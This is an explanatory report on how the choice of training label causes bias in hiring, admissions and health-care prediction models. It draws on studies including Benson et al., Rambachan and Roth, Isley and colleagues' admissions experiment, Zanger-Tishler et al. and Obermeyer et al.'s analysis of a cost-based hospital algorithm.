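Labels from the same firm can conflict. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain. Every year, supervisors rated each employee as low, medium or high on past performance and on "potential", a forecast of what the person could contribute in future. They often judged performance against targets such as sales or stock levels.

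| Outcome | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Top performance rating | 7.4% more likely |
| Highest potential rating | 28% less likely |
| Promotion | 13% less likely |
| Leaving the firm | Less likely |

For the same employees at this firm, a model trained on performance or tenure would tend to score women higher, while one trained on potential or promotion would tend to score men higher.

Differences in potential ratings accounted for up to half of the promotion gap between men and women. These differences might be justified if they forecast performance correctly, so Benson and colleagues compared men and women who had received the same performance and potential ratings. The women got higher performance ratings the following year, whether they stayed in the same job or moved up. Supervisors still gave women lower potential ratings again.

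Comparing averages can mislead, because promoted women might do better than promoted men if more of them are outstanding, even if everyone faced the same standard. Comparing people who only just got promoted is more informative. Benson and colleagues did this by using variation in how many promotions were available at different times and in different roles. Among people who only just got promoted, women later outperformed men, which suggests that the firm was promoting too few women.

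Performance ratings are opinions too, but supervisors seem unlikely to have inflated women's to make up for low potential ratings, because the firm did not show employees their ratings. The firm's detailed sales figures also show that women on the sales staff did better than men. Men were more likely to leave after the firm passed them over for promotion, and Benson and colleagues suspect that supervisors gave men higher potential ratings partly to keep them. The abstract of a later version, in *Data and Code for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025), names this and stereotyping as the two mechanisms. If that is right, a label called "potential" partly measures how likely someone is to quit.

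The ratings still contained useful information. Benson and colleagues calculated that ignoring both potential ratings and gender would nearly eliminate the gender gap in promotions but lower the average performance of the people promoted. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would close the gap and improve predicted performance, at least until supervisors learned to lower women's ratings in anticipation of the adjustment. The data come from one firm and cover only people who already worked there, so they provide little evidence about the applicants it turned away.

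### When a biased decision-maker produces a model with the opposite bias

If a firm sets a higher bar for women, the women who clear it will be unusually good, and a model trained on their performance may rate women above men. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal. In their baseline model, a stronger bias against a group leads the algorithm to favour that group more. This happens when labels exist only for people the decision-maker selected, and the bias affects selection but not the labels.

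Suppose 100 men and 100 women have identical résumés. Interviews show that each group has 30 strong applicants, 40 middling ones and 30 weak ones, whose chances of doing the job well are 80, 50 and 20 per cent respectively. Nobody records the interview results. A biased manager hires the strong and middling men but only the strong women.

| Label | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 70% | 30% |
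| Did the job well, among those hired | 63% | 80% |
| Same, if managers overlook a quarter of women's successes | 63% | 60% |
| Would do the job well, among all applicants | 50% | 50% |

The same manager's decisions produce a model that favours men by 40 points if the label is "hired" and women by 17 points if it is performance. Both models are wrong, since the two groups of applicants are equally good. The reversal disappears in the third row, which could easily happen in practice because the managers who choose staff often rate them as well. It would also disappear if the firm recorded the interview results, since the model could then learn that strong women and strong men do equally well.

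Rambachan and Roth illustrated their results with a simulation of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. Police learn what a person is carrying only if they choose to search that person. The theory does not establish how often the conditions for reversal hold in hiring, which remains an open question.

### Interviewing the applicants a model is unsure about

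A model trained on the people a firm selected has little information about anyone else, and it will not gain more if it keeps choosing similar people. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested an alternative with data from a Fortune 500 company recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. Their models chose whom to interview, and the label was whether that person would then receive and accept an offer.

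They compared an ordinary supervised model, which chose applicants with the highest predicted chance of success, with an "upper confidence bound" model, which gave credit for uncertainty. In simplified form, it ranked each applicant by

score = p + u

where p is the predicted chance and u is a margin that grows with the model's uncertainty. Take two applicants with p = 0.20. One resembles hundreds of past interviewees, so u is only 0.02 and the score is 0.22. The other has an unusual background, so u is 0.10 and the score is 0.30. The firm interviews the second applicant and adds the outcome to the training data, which makes the model more certain about similar people later.

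| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with credit for uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models picked applicants who were much more likely to be hired than those the recruiters picked. Compared with the recruiters, the supervised model cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The exploring model more than doubled that share, though the hiring rate among its picks was five percentage points lower than the supervised model's. It still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did after race, ethnicity and gender were removed from its data. Both models also chose more women than recruiters did.

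The hiring rates are estimates, because the models often picked people the firm never interviewed. Li, Raymond and Bergman inferred these applicants' outcomes from those of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something missing from the data, but they saw little besides the résumé. The company also assigned applicants to screeners at random, and applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones.

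Exploration lets a model learn about applicants unlike those the firm interviewed in the past, but the firm's interviewers still decide who gets an offer. If they underrate a group, interviewing more of its members will teach the model that the group does badly. The label also counts an excellent candidate who takes a better job elsewhere as a failure, although the results were similar when the researchers used offers alone. For a small subset of hires, the researchers also had later performance ratings and promotion records. Their models' scores were more positively related to both than the scores of a model that imitated recruiters. This is modest support for the label, since ratings and promotions are also flawed measures.

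### What US law asks of the outcome measure

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one group, even if nobody intended this. This effect is called disparate impact. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Plaintiffs can respond that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

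The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, explain how employers can show that a test is job-related. Barocas and Selbst describe two ways to do this that matter for hiring models. An employer can show that scores predict important elements of job performance, or it can show both that the test measures a trait such as honesty and that the trait matters for important parts of the work.

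The Guidelines also set conditions for the outcome measure, or criterion, which should represent important work behaviour or results. Employers can use production, errors, absence, lateness or length of service without a full analysis of the job if they can show that these matter. They can use supervisors' ratings if a study of the job supports this, but they should design the ratings carefully. They should also check every criterion for anything that would unfairly alter a group's scores. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a validation study in which supervisors had ranked workers by a standard so vague that nobody could tell what they were judging.

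Under these rules, accurately predicting past hires does not validate a model, because getting hired is not job performance. Distinguishing current employees from random profiles does not validate it either, unless its scores also predict how well people work. Biased ratings are harder to catch, because a model that predicts them well will show the required correlation. Only the check on the criterion itself would reveal the bias. The law review article *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes that courts ask whether an algorithm reflects a job's essential functions, as identified by a proper job analysis. This would direct more attention to the choice of label.

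The Guidelines are not a statute, but Bommasani and colleagues still treated them as the relevant standard in June 2026. But federal enforcement has moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and later that year the EEOC told staff to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. Applicants can still sue, because an executive order cannot repeal Title VII, which has explicitly covered disparate impact since 1991. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear how the order would affect future employment discrimination policy.

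The most prominent private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its products, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that the judge ruled that federal law could treat Workday as an employer, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. In June 2026 the judge was considering whether Workday could also be liable under Californian law. *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) covered the case in August.

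Dunham does not specify what the software was trained to predict, and no public source appears to settle the question. If it was trained on clients' past rejections, the case would be about a model reproducing past decisions. If it only compares an applicant's skills with the job description, there may be no trained label, and any bias would have to come from the job requirements or the matching.

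### Hiring tools that pass bias audits

Auditors of hiring software usually compare selection rates. By a common rule of thumb, a tool needs closer scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most selected group. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, stress that this is not a legal rule and that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. They also consider it crude because it flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones.

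Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, applied the four-fifths threshold and a test of statistical significance to about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from White people and 52.5 per cent from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were also well above the threshold, which agreed with an earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers.

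The results differed when the researchers examined each position separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3 per cent on Asian applicants. These positions received 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications and 15 per cent of Asian applicants'. Equal recommendation rates there would have produced about 41,000 more recommendations for the two groups. The true numbers are probably higher, because most applicants did not state their race and the researchers had to leave out positions with too few who did.

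A hypothetical vendor with two jobs shows how an average can conceal this.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.40 |
| Finance job | 35 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.64 |
| Both jobs | 105 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 1.00 |

The vendor gets a perfect score on the combined audit even though Black applicants for the finance job are at a disadvantage. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but its guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers and does not address how combined results can differ from separate ones. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position separately.

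They also found that the same people tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In the résumé experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, by contrast, repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance. An applicant loses one job because of an error in one employer's measure of merit, but related models from a single vendor can repeat the error at many employers.

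Like demographic parity, the four-fifths threshold compares only selection rates, so even an audit of each position cannot show whether the label measures merit. A position could have a ratio of 1.00 even if the best applicants in both groups were rejected. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance.

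## Admissions scores: an experiment with bias added to the label

Researchers who study a real hiring model can rarely tell how much bias it learned from its label, because nobody recorded which applicants were best. Isley and colleagues, who proposed the rival explanation of Amazon's tool, avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. They took real applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, and shifted them in favour of men by a known amount. They could then measure how much of the added bias a model learned.

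*GRADE*, by Waters and Miikkulainen, describes a system that learned from historical data to predict how likely a committee at the University of Texas at Austin was to admit each applicant to its computer science PhD. The label was the committee's decision, so accuracy meant agreement with the committee. Inside Higher Ed reported that the department began using the system in 2013 and stopped using it in 2020, and that critics feared it encoded human bias.

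### A bias of known size

Isley and colleagues used 1,112 applications to a public policy programme from the 2025–26 admissions round. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and several short essays. Officers had scored every applicant from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17. Let Y* be the officers' score, which the experiment treats as the construct. The altered label Y is

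Y = Y* + r for a man
Y = Y* − r for a woman

where r is a random number, drawn separately for each applicant, with an average of b and a standard deviation of 1. If b is 1, a man and a woman whom the officers both scored at 14 get labels of about 15 and 13. The average advantage to men is therefore 2b. The researchers varied b from 0 to 2.5, which gave men an advantage of up to five points.

The researchers used a language model to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar texts get similar numbers. This gave each applicant about 1,000 features, none of which a person could interpret. The researchers left out gender and other demographic details. They trained a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its weights small, to predict Y.

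To measure the model's bias, the researchers used the method of the résumé experiments described earlier. A language model wrote a male and a female version of each application by changing pronouns, titles, family words such as "daughter" and references to single-sex organisations. Each version also got a new name, taken from a past applicant of the matching gender from the same country. The audit bias is the average score of the male versions minus the average score of the female versions.

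### How much of the bias a model inherits

The earlier formula for a model without a group column applies here, with a construct gap of b for men and −b for women. If π(x) is the probability that an applicant with features x is a man, then

E[Y | x] = E[Y* | x] + bπ(x) − b(1 − π(x)) = E[Y* | x] + b(2π(x) − 1)

An applicant whose file is unmistakably a man's gains b points, and one whose file is unmistakably a woman's loses b points. An applicant whose file gives no clue gains and loses nothing. Rewriting a female version as a male one raises π(x), so

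audit bias with the altered label = audit bias with the true score + 2b × average rise in π

Isley and colleagues estimated the average rise at 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. They estimated the audit bias with the true score at −0.64, which means that a model trained on the unaltered scores favoured women. For b = 1, the formula gives

−0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91 = 1.18

The same application would score 1.18 points higher in its male version. At b = 2.5, the difference would be 3.91 points. The models' measured bias roughly matched these predictions. A different embedding, for which the average rise was only 0.67, passed on less of the bias, as the formula predicts.

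At b = 0.35 the two terms cancel. An auditor who swapped names and pronouns would then find no bias, although the label gives men an unearned advantage of 0.7 points. (The estimate of −0.64 has a margin of 0.56 either way, so the true crossing point could be some distance from 0.35.)

The negative starting value is the slight preference for women mentioned in the previous section. It probably reflects information missing from the embeddings rather than favouritism by the officers. When the researchers compared men and women with similar relevant qualifications, the men scored 0.17 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

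Isley and colleagues then simulated admitting the top fifth of applicants by predicted score. As b rose, the share of women among those admitted fell steeply, reaching about zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted group also fell, because men with lower true scores replaced women with higher ones.

Women's share of places falls steeply because only the highest-ranked applicants are admitted. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and each group's predicted scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the averages are equal, women get half of the places. If the men's average is one point higher, women get 28 per cent, and if it is four points higher, they get less than 0.5 per cent.

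### Four ways to hide gender from a model

Since a model inherits the bias through features that reveal gender, the natural remedy is to use features that don't. To measure how much a set of features reveals, the researchers trained another model to predict gender from it and calculated the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. It ranges from 50 per cent for guessing to 100 per cent for a model that always ranks the man higher. The AUC for the original embeddings was 99.6 per cent.

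One remedy, called orthogonalization, adjusts the features until they no longer correlate with gender. If it removes all information about gender, the model must admit men and women in proportion to how many of each apply, which is demographic parity. This is a mistake when the groups differ in true quality. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 200 places, and the best 200 applicants are 120 women and 80 men. The model will admit about 100 of each, so at least 20 of the women among the best 200 will be rejected. In the experiment, orthogonalization admitted a group with lower true scores than the rubric described below did, and some audit bias remained. Isley and colleagues add that American courts might treat the method as illegal gender balancing.

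Before making the embedding, the researchers redacted each file by replacing "he" and "she" with "they" and the applicant's name with a placeholder. This makes the male and female versions identical, so the audit bias is zero by construction. But a model could still predict gender from the redacted files with an AUC of 81.3 per cent, using subtler patterns in the text. Suppose one redacted file has a 70 per cent chance of being a man's and another a 30 per cent chance. With b = 1, the first gains 0.4 points from the biased label and the second loses 0.4. The audit cannot detect this difference, because it changes only the words that redaction has already removed.

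Averaging does not change the model. Each application is scored twice, once in its male version and once in its female version, and the final score is a weighted average of the two, so the audit bias is again zero by construction. This worked better than redaction or orthogonalization, probably because a model given names and pronouns ties most of the label's bias to them, and averaging then cancels that bias.

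But averaging cancels every effect of those words, including useful ones. With b = 0, the original model favoured women by 0.64 points, which apparently made up for information missing from the embeddings. Averaging with equal weights takes 0.32 points from each woman and gives 0.32 to each man, without restoring that information. The resulting class had substantially fewer women and weaker academic preparation than the one chosen with the rubric.

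Isley and colleagues recommend the fourth method, which discards the embeddings. With the programme's admissions staff, they listed 396 items that officers consider relevant: 335 from transcripts, such as the grade in a microeconomics course, 39 from letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series filled in the items from the documents. The resulting "rubric embeddings" predicted gender with an AUC of only 61.7 per cent.

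| Features or method | AUC for gender | Audit bias | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 99.6% | Grows with b | Almost no women at b = 2.5 |
| Orthogonalization | – | Moderate | Lower true scores than with the rubric |
| Redaction | 81.3% | Zero by construction | Label bias persists through subtler cues |
| Averaging | – | Zero by construction | Fewer women than with the rubric |
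| Rubric | 61.7% | Close to zero | Most balanced class, highest true scores |

The rubric gave the best results on gender balance and true score at every level of b, but not on some other measures, such as the admitted students' earlier grades and test scores. The researchers also tried random subsets of the rubric model's features. With only a tenth of the features, the audit bias was still close to zero, but the model chose weaker applicants. A small set of relevant features is therefore enough to pass the audit, but the model needs a larger set to find the best applicants.

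### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Isley and colleagues also trained a "kitchen sink" model on the rubric and the embeddings together. It predicted the biased label more accurately than a model trained on the rubric alone, but it predicted the true score less accurately. This differs from what developers usually expect, which is that extra data will help or, at worst, make no difference. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved conditions under which extra data makes predictions of the true outcome less accurate.

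The main example is a model that predicts future arrests in order to estimate future crime. Suppose two people each have two past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district where half of offences lead to arrest, and the other lives where a quarter do. The first has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. If policing is the only relevant difference between the districts, the second person is more likely to offend again. But the first may be more likely to be arrested again, and a model that knows the district will then give that person the higher score. A model that doesn't know the district would at least rate them equally.

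*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, sets out the equations for a simulation of this example. Every quantity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Policing and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past and future behaviour are correlated. The table shows the typical errors (root mean squared errors) that follow from these equations if the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour.

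| Features used to predict arrests | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.91 | 1.07 |

The model with both features is clearly the most accurate on the label, which is the usual test, but it predicts behaviour less well than giving everyone the same score would.

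The theorem compares a model that uses only the features X with one that also uses an extra feature Z. Both learn the label Y. Let Ŷ be the prediction of the larger model. When both models are judged by their mean squared error on the construct,

error with Z − error without Z = G − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y* | X)]

G is the amount by which Z reduces the mean squared error on the label, and it is never negative. The covariance measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions also have more of the construct. If they do not, the right-hand side cannot be negative, and Z does more harm the better it predicts the label.

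Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler condition for a single feature that enters the prediction linearly. The feature should be left out if, after adjusting for the other features, its correlations with the label and with the construct have opposite signs. In the simulation, among people with the same number of past arrests, those living in heavily policed areas tend to have more future arrests but commit less future crime.

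Let c be the weight that a linear model gives Z when it learns the label, and c* the weight it would give Z if it could learn the construct. The formula implies that, for positive c, including Z makes the model worse whenever c is more than twice c*. In the simulation, c is 0.37 and c* is −0.08, and opposite signs are enough to make a feature harmful. Even when the signs match, a relevant feature can make the model worse if the label exaggerates its importance enough.

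The same rule shows why gender cues are so damaging in the admissions experiment. If the difference of 0.17 points between similarly qualified men and women is the weight that being male deserves, a model trained on the altered label would give being male a weight of 0.17 + 2b. That is more than twice the deserved weight once b exceeds about 0.09, which is tiny on a scale from 4 to 20.

Developers can calculate a feature's correlation with the label, but they usually have to assume its correlation with the construct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one American county. The records contained later arrests but not later crimes, so the researchers simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were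 less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, and worsened predictions when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

Developers have traditionally assumed that more information helps a model, and this still holds under the theorem if the label differs from the construct only by random noise unrelated to the features. When the noise is not random, a rubric is a way to decide what to leave out. Isley and colleagues argue that the officers base their scores almost entirely on what the 396 items record. Once a model has those items, the rest of the documents can add little information about the true score but a good deal about the bias.

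### Officers' scores as the truth

That argument fits this experiment unusually well, because the rubric and the "true" score both come from the admissions officers' judgement. The researchers built the items from the officers' scoring guide, watched the officers work, and looked for missing information when early predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgements, so it is not surprising that the finished rubric predicts those judgements well. If the officers consistently overlooked some sign of talent, both the rubric and the score would leave it out, and the experiment would count the omission as correct.

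The officers' scores also combine several qualities. *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same programme, which weights and adds up ratings for academics, leadership, service and "receptiveness". As in job evaluation, different weights would give different totals.

Officers may also react to things the guide does not mention. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five officers at a public policy programme, apparently the same one, to rate essays and guess whether AI had written them. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether AI had in fact written them. A commercial detector classified about a third of the suspected essays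 as human-written.

The programme prohibited the use of AI, so some penalty may be fair, but when an honest applicant loses points because an officer wrongly suspects AI use, the the score has a construct gap. The programme overhauled its process before the round that supplied the experiment's 1,112 scores, so they may not contain this error. The error still shows how an officer's hunch can affect a score that a model would later be trained to predict.

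To rely less on officers' opinions, the researchers repeated the experiment with first-year grades in required quantitative courses, for students who had enrolled in 2024. They raised men's grades and lowered women's, and again the students selected with the rubric had higher real grades than those selected with the embeddings. This is better evidence because the rubric was not built to reproduce grades. But only students who enrolled have grades, and grades don't measure leadership or service. Gaebler and colleagues found that even a model with test scores and details from the whole application explained only about 35 per cent of the variation in first-semester grades in economics and statistics. If the construct is later performance, the documents may contain useful information that no one thought to put in a rubric, and discarding it could be a real loss.

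### Wrong weights on legitimate items

The bias in the main experiment depended only on gender and, apart from random variation, was the same for every man and every woman. Real prejudice may be more selective. An officer might underrate only women who apply from engineering, or only those who mention children. The embeddings also passed on a similar bias in favour of white applicants, and the rubric largely did not, but that bias was also uniform and added in the same way.

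Even a uniform bias can distort a rubric. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 60 per cent of the women but only 30 per cent of the men have long experience in public service. Suppose also that the experience is truly worth 2 points and b is 1. Women are two thirds of the applicants with the experience, so the label understates that group by a third of a point on average. Women are 36 per cent of the applicants without it, so the label overstates that group by 0.27 points on average. A model whose only input is public service will therefore value it at about 1.4 points instead of 2. Women lose more as a group, but every man with the experience also loses. An audit that changes names and pronouns would not detect the distortion, because public service has the same value in both versions of an application.

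Isley and colleagues also tested a stronger distortion. They raised the labels of applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's, rather than favouring men directly. They also removed the model's usual penalty on large weights for these majors. The rubric model still had almost no audit bias and still admitted more women than the embedding model. But as the advantage given to these majors grew, the true scores of the people the rubric model admitted fell, eventually below those of the people the embedding model admitted.

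The rubric could not correct the bias because a major is a legitimate item, and the model could not detect that the label overvalued it. Correcting the weight would require outside knowledge of how much an economics degree should count, just as altering labels or reweighting training examples requires outside knowledge of the bias. Officers may disagree about the right weight, but they could at least see the one the model used and debate it.

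The items can also be biased. One records how strongly a recommender endorses the applicant, and a recommender who underrates women will write weaker letters for them. The language model that reads the letters may add further bias. When the researchers changed the gender in the documents and extracted the items again, most differences were close to zero, but some were detectable. They did not repeat the extraction with a different language model.

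All of the admissions data came from one programme, where officers had a detailed scoring guide and applicants submitted full transcripts, which supplied 335 of the 396 items. Isley and colleagues expect similar results wherever experts can state clearly what they want, including in hiring, but they have not tested this. An employer with only a résumé and a short application form would have far fewer items, and the subset experiment suggests that a shorter rubric would pass the same audit but lead to weaker hires.

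## Health spending as a measure of medical need

Isley and colleagues had to add bias to their admissions scores because nobody knew how much the originals already contained. Hospital records can reveal a gap that no experimenter introduced, because they show both what a patient cost and how ill the patient was. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such records to study commercial software that American hospitals relied on to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to know who needed care most, but the software used cost as its label. The study covers one company's product and patients from 2013 to 2015, so it does not describe current software.

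### The programme and its cut-offs

High-risk care management programmes offer patients with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. They are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical spending in the next. Its features included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent further information to the patient's primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

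Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Many patients appeared in more than one year, which gave 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. All were insured, about 71 per cent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

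The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score, first by how much their care later cost and then by how many active chronic conditions they had, such as diabetes, high blood pressure and heart failure.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

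Black and White patients with the same score had costs that differed by only 3 or 4 per cent, so the score was well calibrated for its label, cost. But at the cut-off for automatic consideration, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients, or about one more per patient on average.

A count of diagnoses misses illnesses that doctors have not diagnosed, so the researchers also checked blood tests and blood pressure readings. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers calculated from other studies that the difference in blood pressure implied a 7.6 per cent difference in mortality, and that the difference in blood sugar control implied a 30 per cent difference. Comparing these health measures at equal scores is the outside-variable test for label bias described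 at the start of the report.

The programme might have improved the health of the people it enrolled, which would have distorted the comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, annual spending is $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients. If we define need, Y*, as the average spending on White patients with that number of conditions, the average construct gap is 0 for White patients and −$1,801 for Black patients. Spending on White patients may not be the right amount, since some of it could be wasteful, but any standard that depends only on the number of conditions gives the same difference between the groups.

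Black patients in the sample had 58 per cent more active chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12 per cent more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. A developer who compared only the groups' average costs would have missed this disparity and could easily have concluded that a cost label favoured Black patients.

### Why hospitals spent less on equally ill patients

Lack of insurance cannot explain the difference, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad explanations from earlier research. The first is poverty, which is more common among Black patients and makes care harder to use even with insurance. A patient may live far from a clinic, have no car, or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment.

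The second is that race affects care more directly, through discrimination or the doctor-patient relationship. In a trial in Oakland, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Other studies have found that doctors perceive Black patients' tolerance of pain differently, and that Black patients trust the health system less, which some researchers trace partly to the Tuskegee study.

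The pattern of spending fits both explanations. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialist visits, but higher costs for emergency care and dialysis. The study does not estimate how much of the $1,801 comes from each possible cause, but each lowers spending without making anyone healthier and so widens the gap between cost and need.

Leaving race out of the features did not remove the bias, because the other features reflected the same unequal care. A patient who saw few specialists last year had lower past costs and fewer recorded procedures, so the algorithm correctly predicted lower spending for the next year. Autor (2025) presents this as a puzzle for students in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, lecture slides for an economics course at MIT. The score excludes race, is calibrated, and is the same for Black and White patients with identical medical histories.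 As a hint, Autor suggests asking what the outcome variable is.

### What the rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent means

Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile. The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise this share to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained model.

The simulation swapped relatively healthy White patients above the cut-off, one at a time, with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions. It stopped when the next White patient to leave the group was as ill as the next Black patient to enter.

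This procedure only replaces White patients with Black patients, so its result is larger than a selection by illness alone would produce. Suppose five healthy White patients are above the cut-off, while five White and five Black patients below it are all equally and seriously ill. The simulation gives all five places to the Black patients. Ranking everyone by illness would leave the ten sick patients tied, and a random draw among them would give Black patients half of the places on average. The figure of 46.5 per cent is therefore a reasonable measure of the disparity, but a poor forecast of what would happen with a better label.

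### Three labels for the same patients

A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same features and method and again excluding race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest.

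The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give these patients' share of the test group's total costs and illnesses.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
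| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the models otherwise look similar, with figures in the three middle columns differing by at most 4.4 percentage points between models. The similarity is clearest for avoidable costs. Patients selected by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7 per cent of these costs and those selected by the chronic-conditions model for 18.2 per cent, a difference that would hardly matter to a hospital choosing between them.

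The overall performance figure is a sum over everybody selected, so it can stay the same while the selection changes. If 14 of 100 places go to Black patients, replacing 13 of the White patients with 13 Black patients who have the same avoidable costs raises the number of Black patients to 27 without changing total avoidable costs. Any measure that adds up outcomes without regard to group has this weakness. Black patients were also only 12 per cent of the sample, so errors affecting them have limited influence on an average over all patients.

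The two models did differ, however, in how much illness they captured. The illness model's patients had 14.8 per cent of all active chronic conditions, about 40 per cent more than the 10.5 per cent for the cost model's patients. A developer who had tested the cost model against illness could have noticed this. But the industry judged its models by how well they predicted cost, and the total-cost model does best on that measure. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a 2016 evaluation by the Society of Actuaries that compared ten widely used algorithms in this way, including the one they studied.

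Doctors helped decide whom to enrol, so they could have corrected for the scores, but they changed little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant in the study's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

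### Predicting A while hoping for B

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) generalize from this case in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. A developer who wants to predict B, such as medical need, but trains a model to predict A, such as cost, can reproduce the racial bias in A and apply it to far more people than any single doctor could. They argue that this mechanism differs from those researchers had previously described, is harder to detect, and extends well beyond health care.

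The hospital case shows why a construct gap is hard to detect. Developers can find signs of several familiar causes of bias. Too few Black patients in the training data would probably make the predictions less accurate for them, and race would appear in the feature list of a model that used it. The cost algorithm showed neither sign, and checking its predictions against recorded costs could not reveal a fault in using cost as the label.

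This bias can arise without anyone being careless. Cost and illness are strongly correlated, since sicker patients usually receive more care, and insurers record costs reliably. Obermeyer and colleagues call the maker's choice of cost reasonable and think its reasonableness makes the mechanism so pernicious. They give examples from other fields, such as credit scores that depend on income and police records that depend on where officers patrol.

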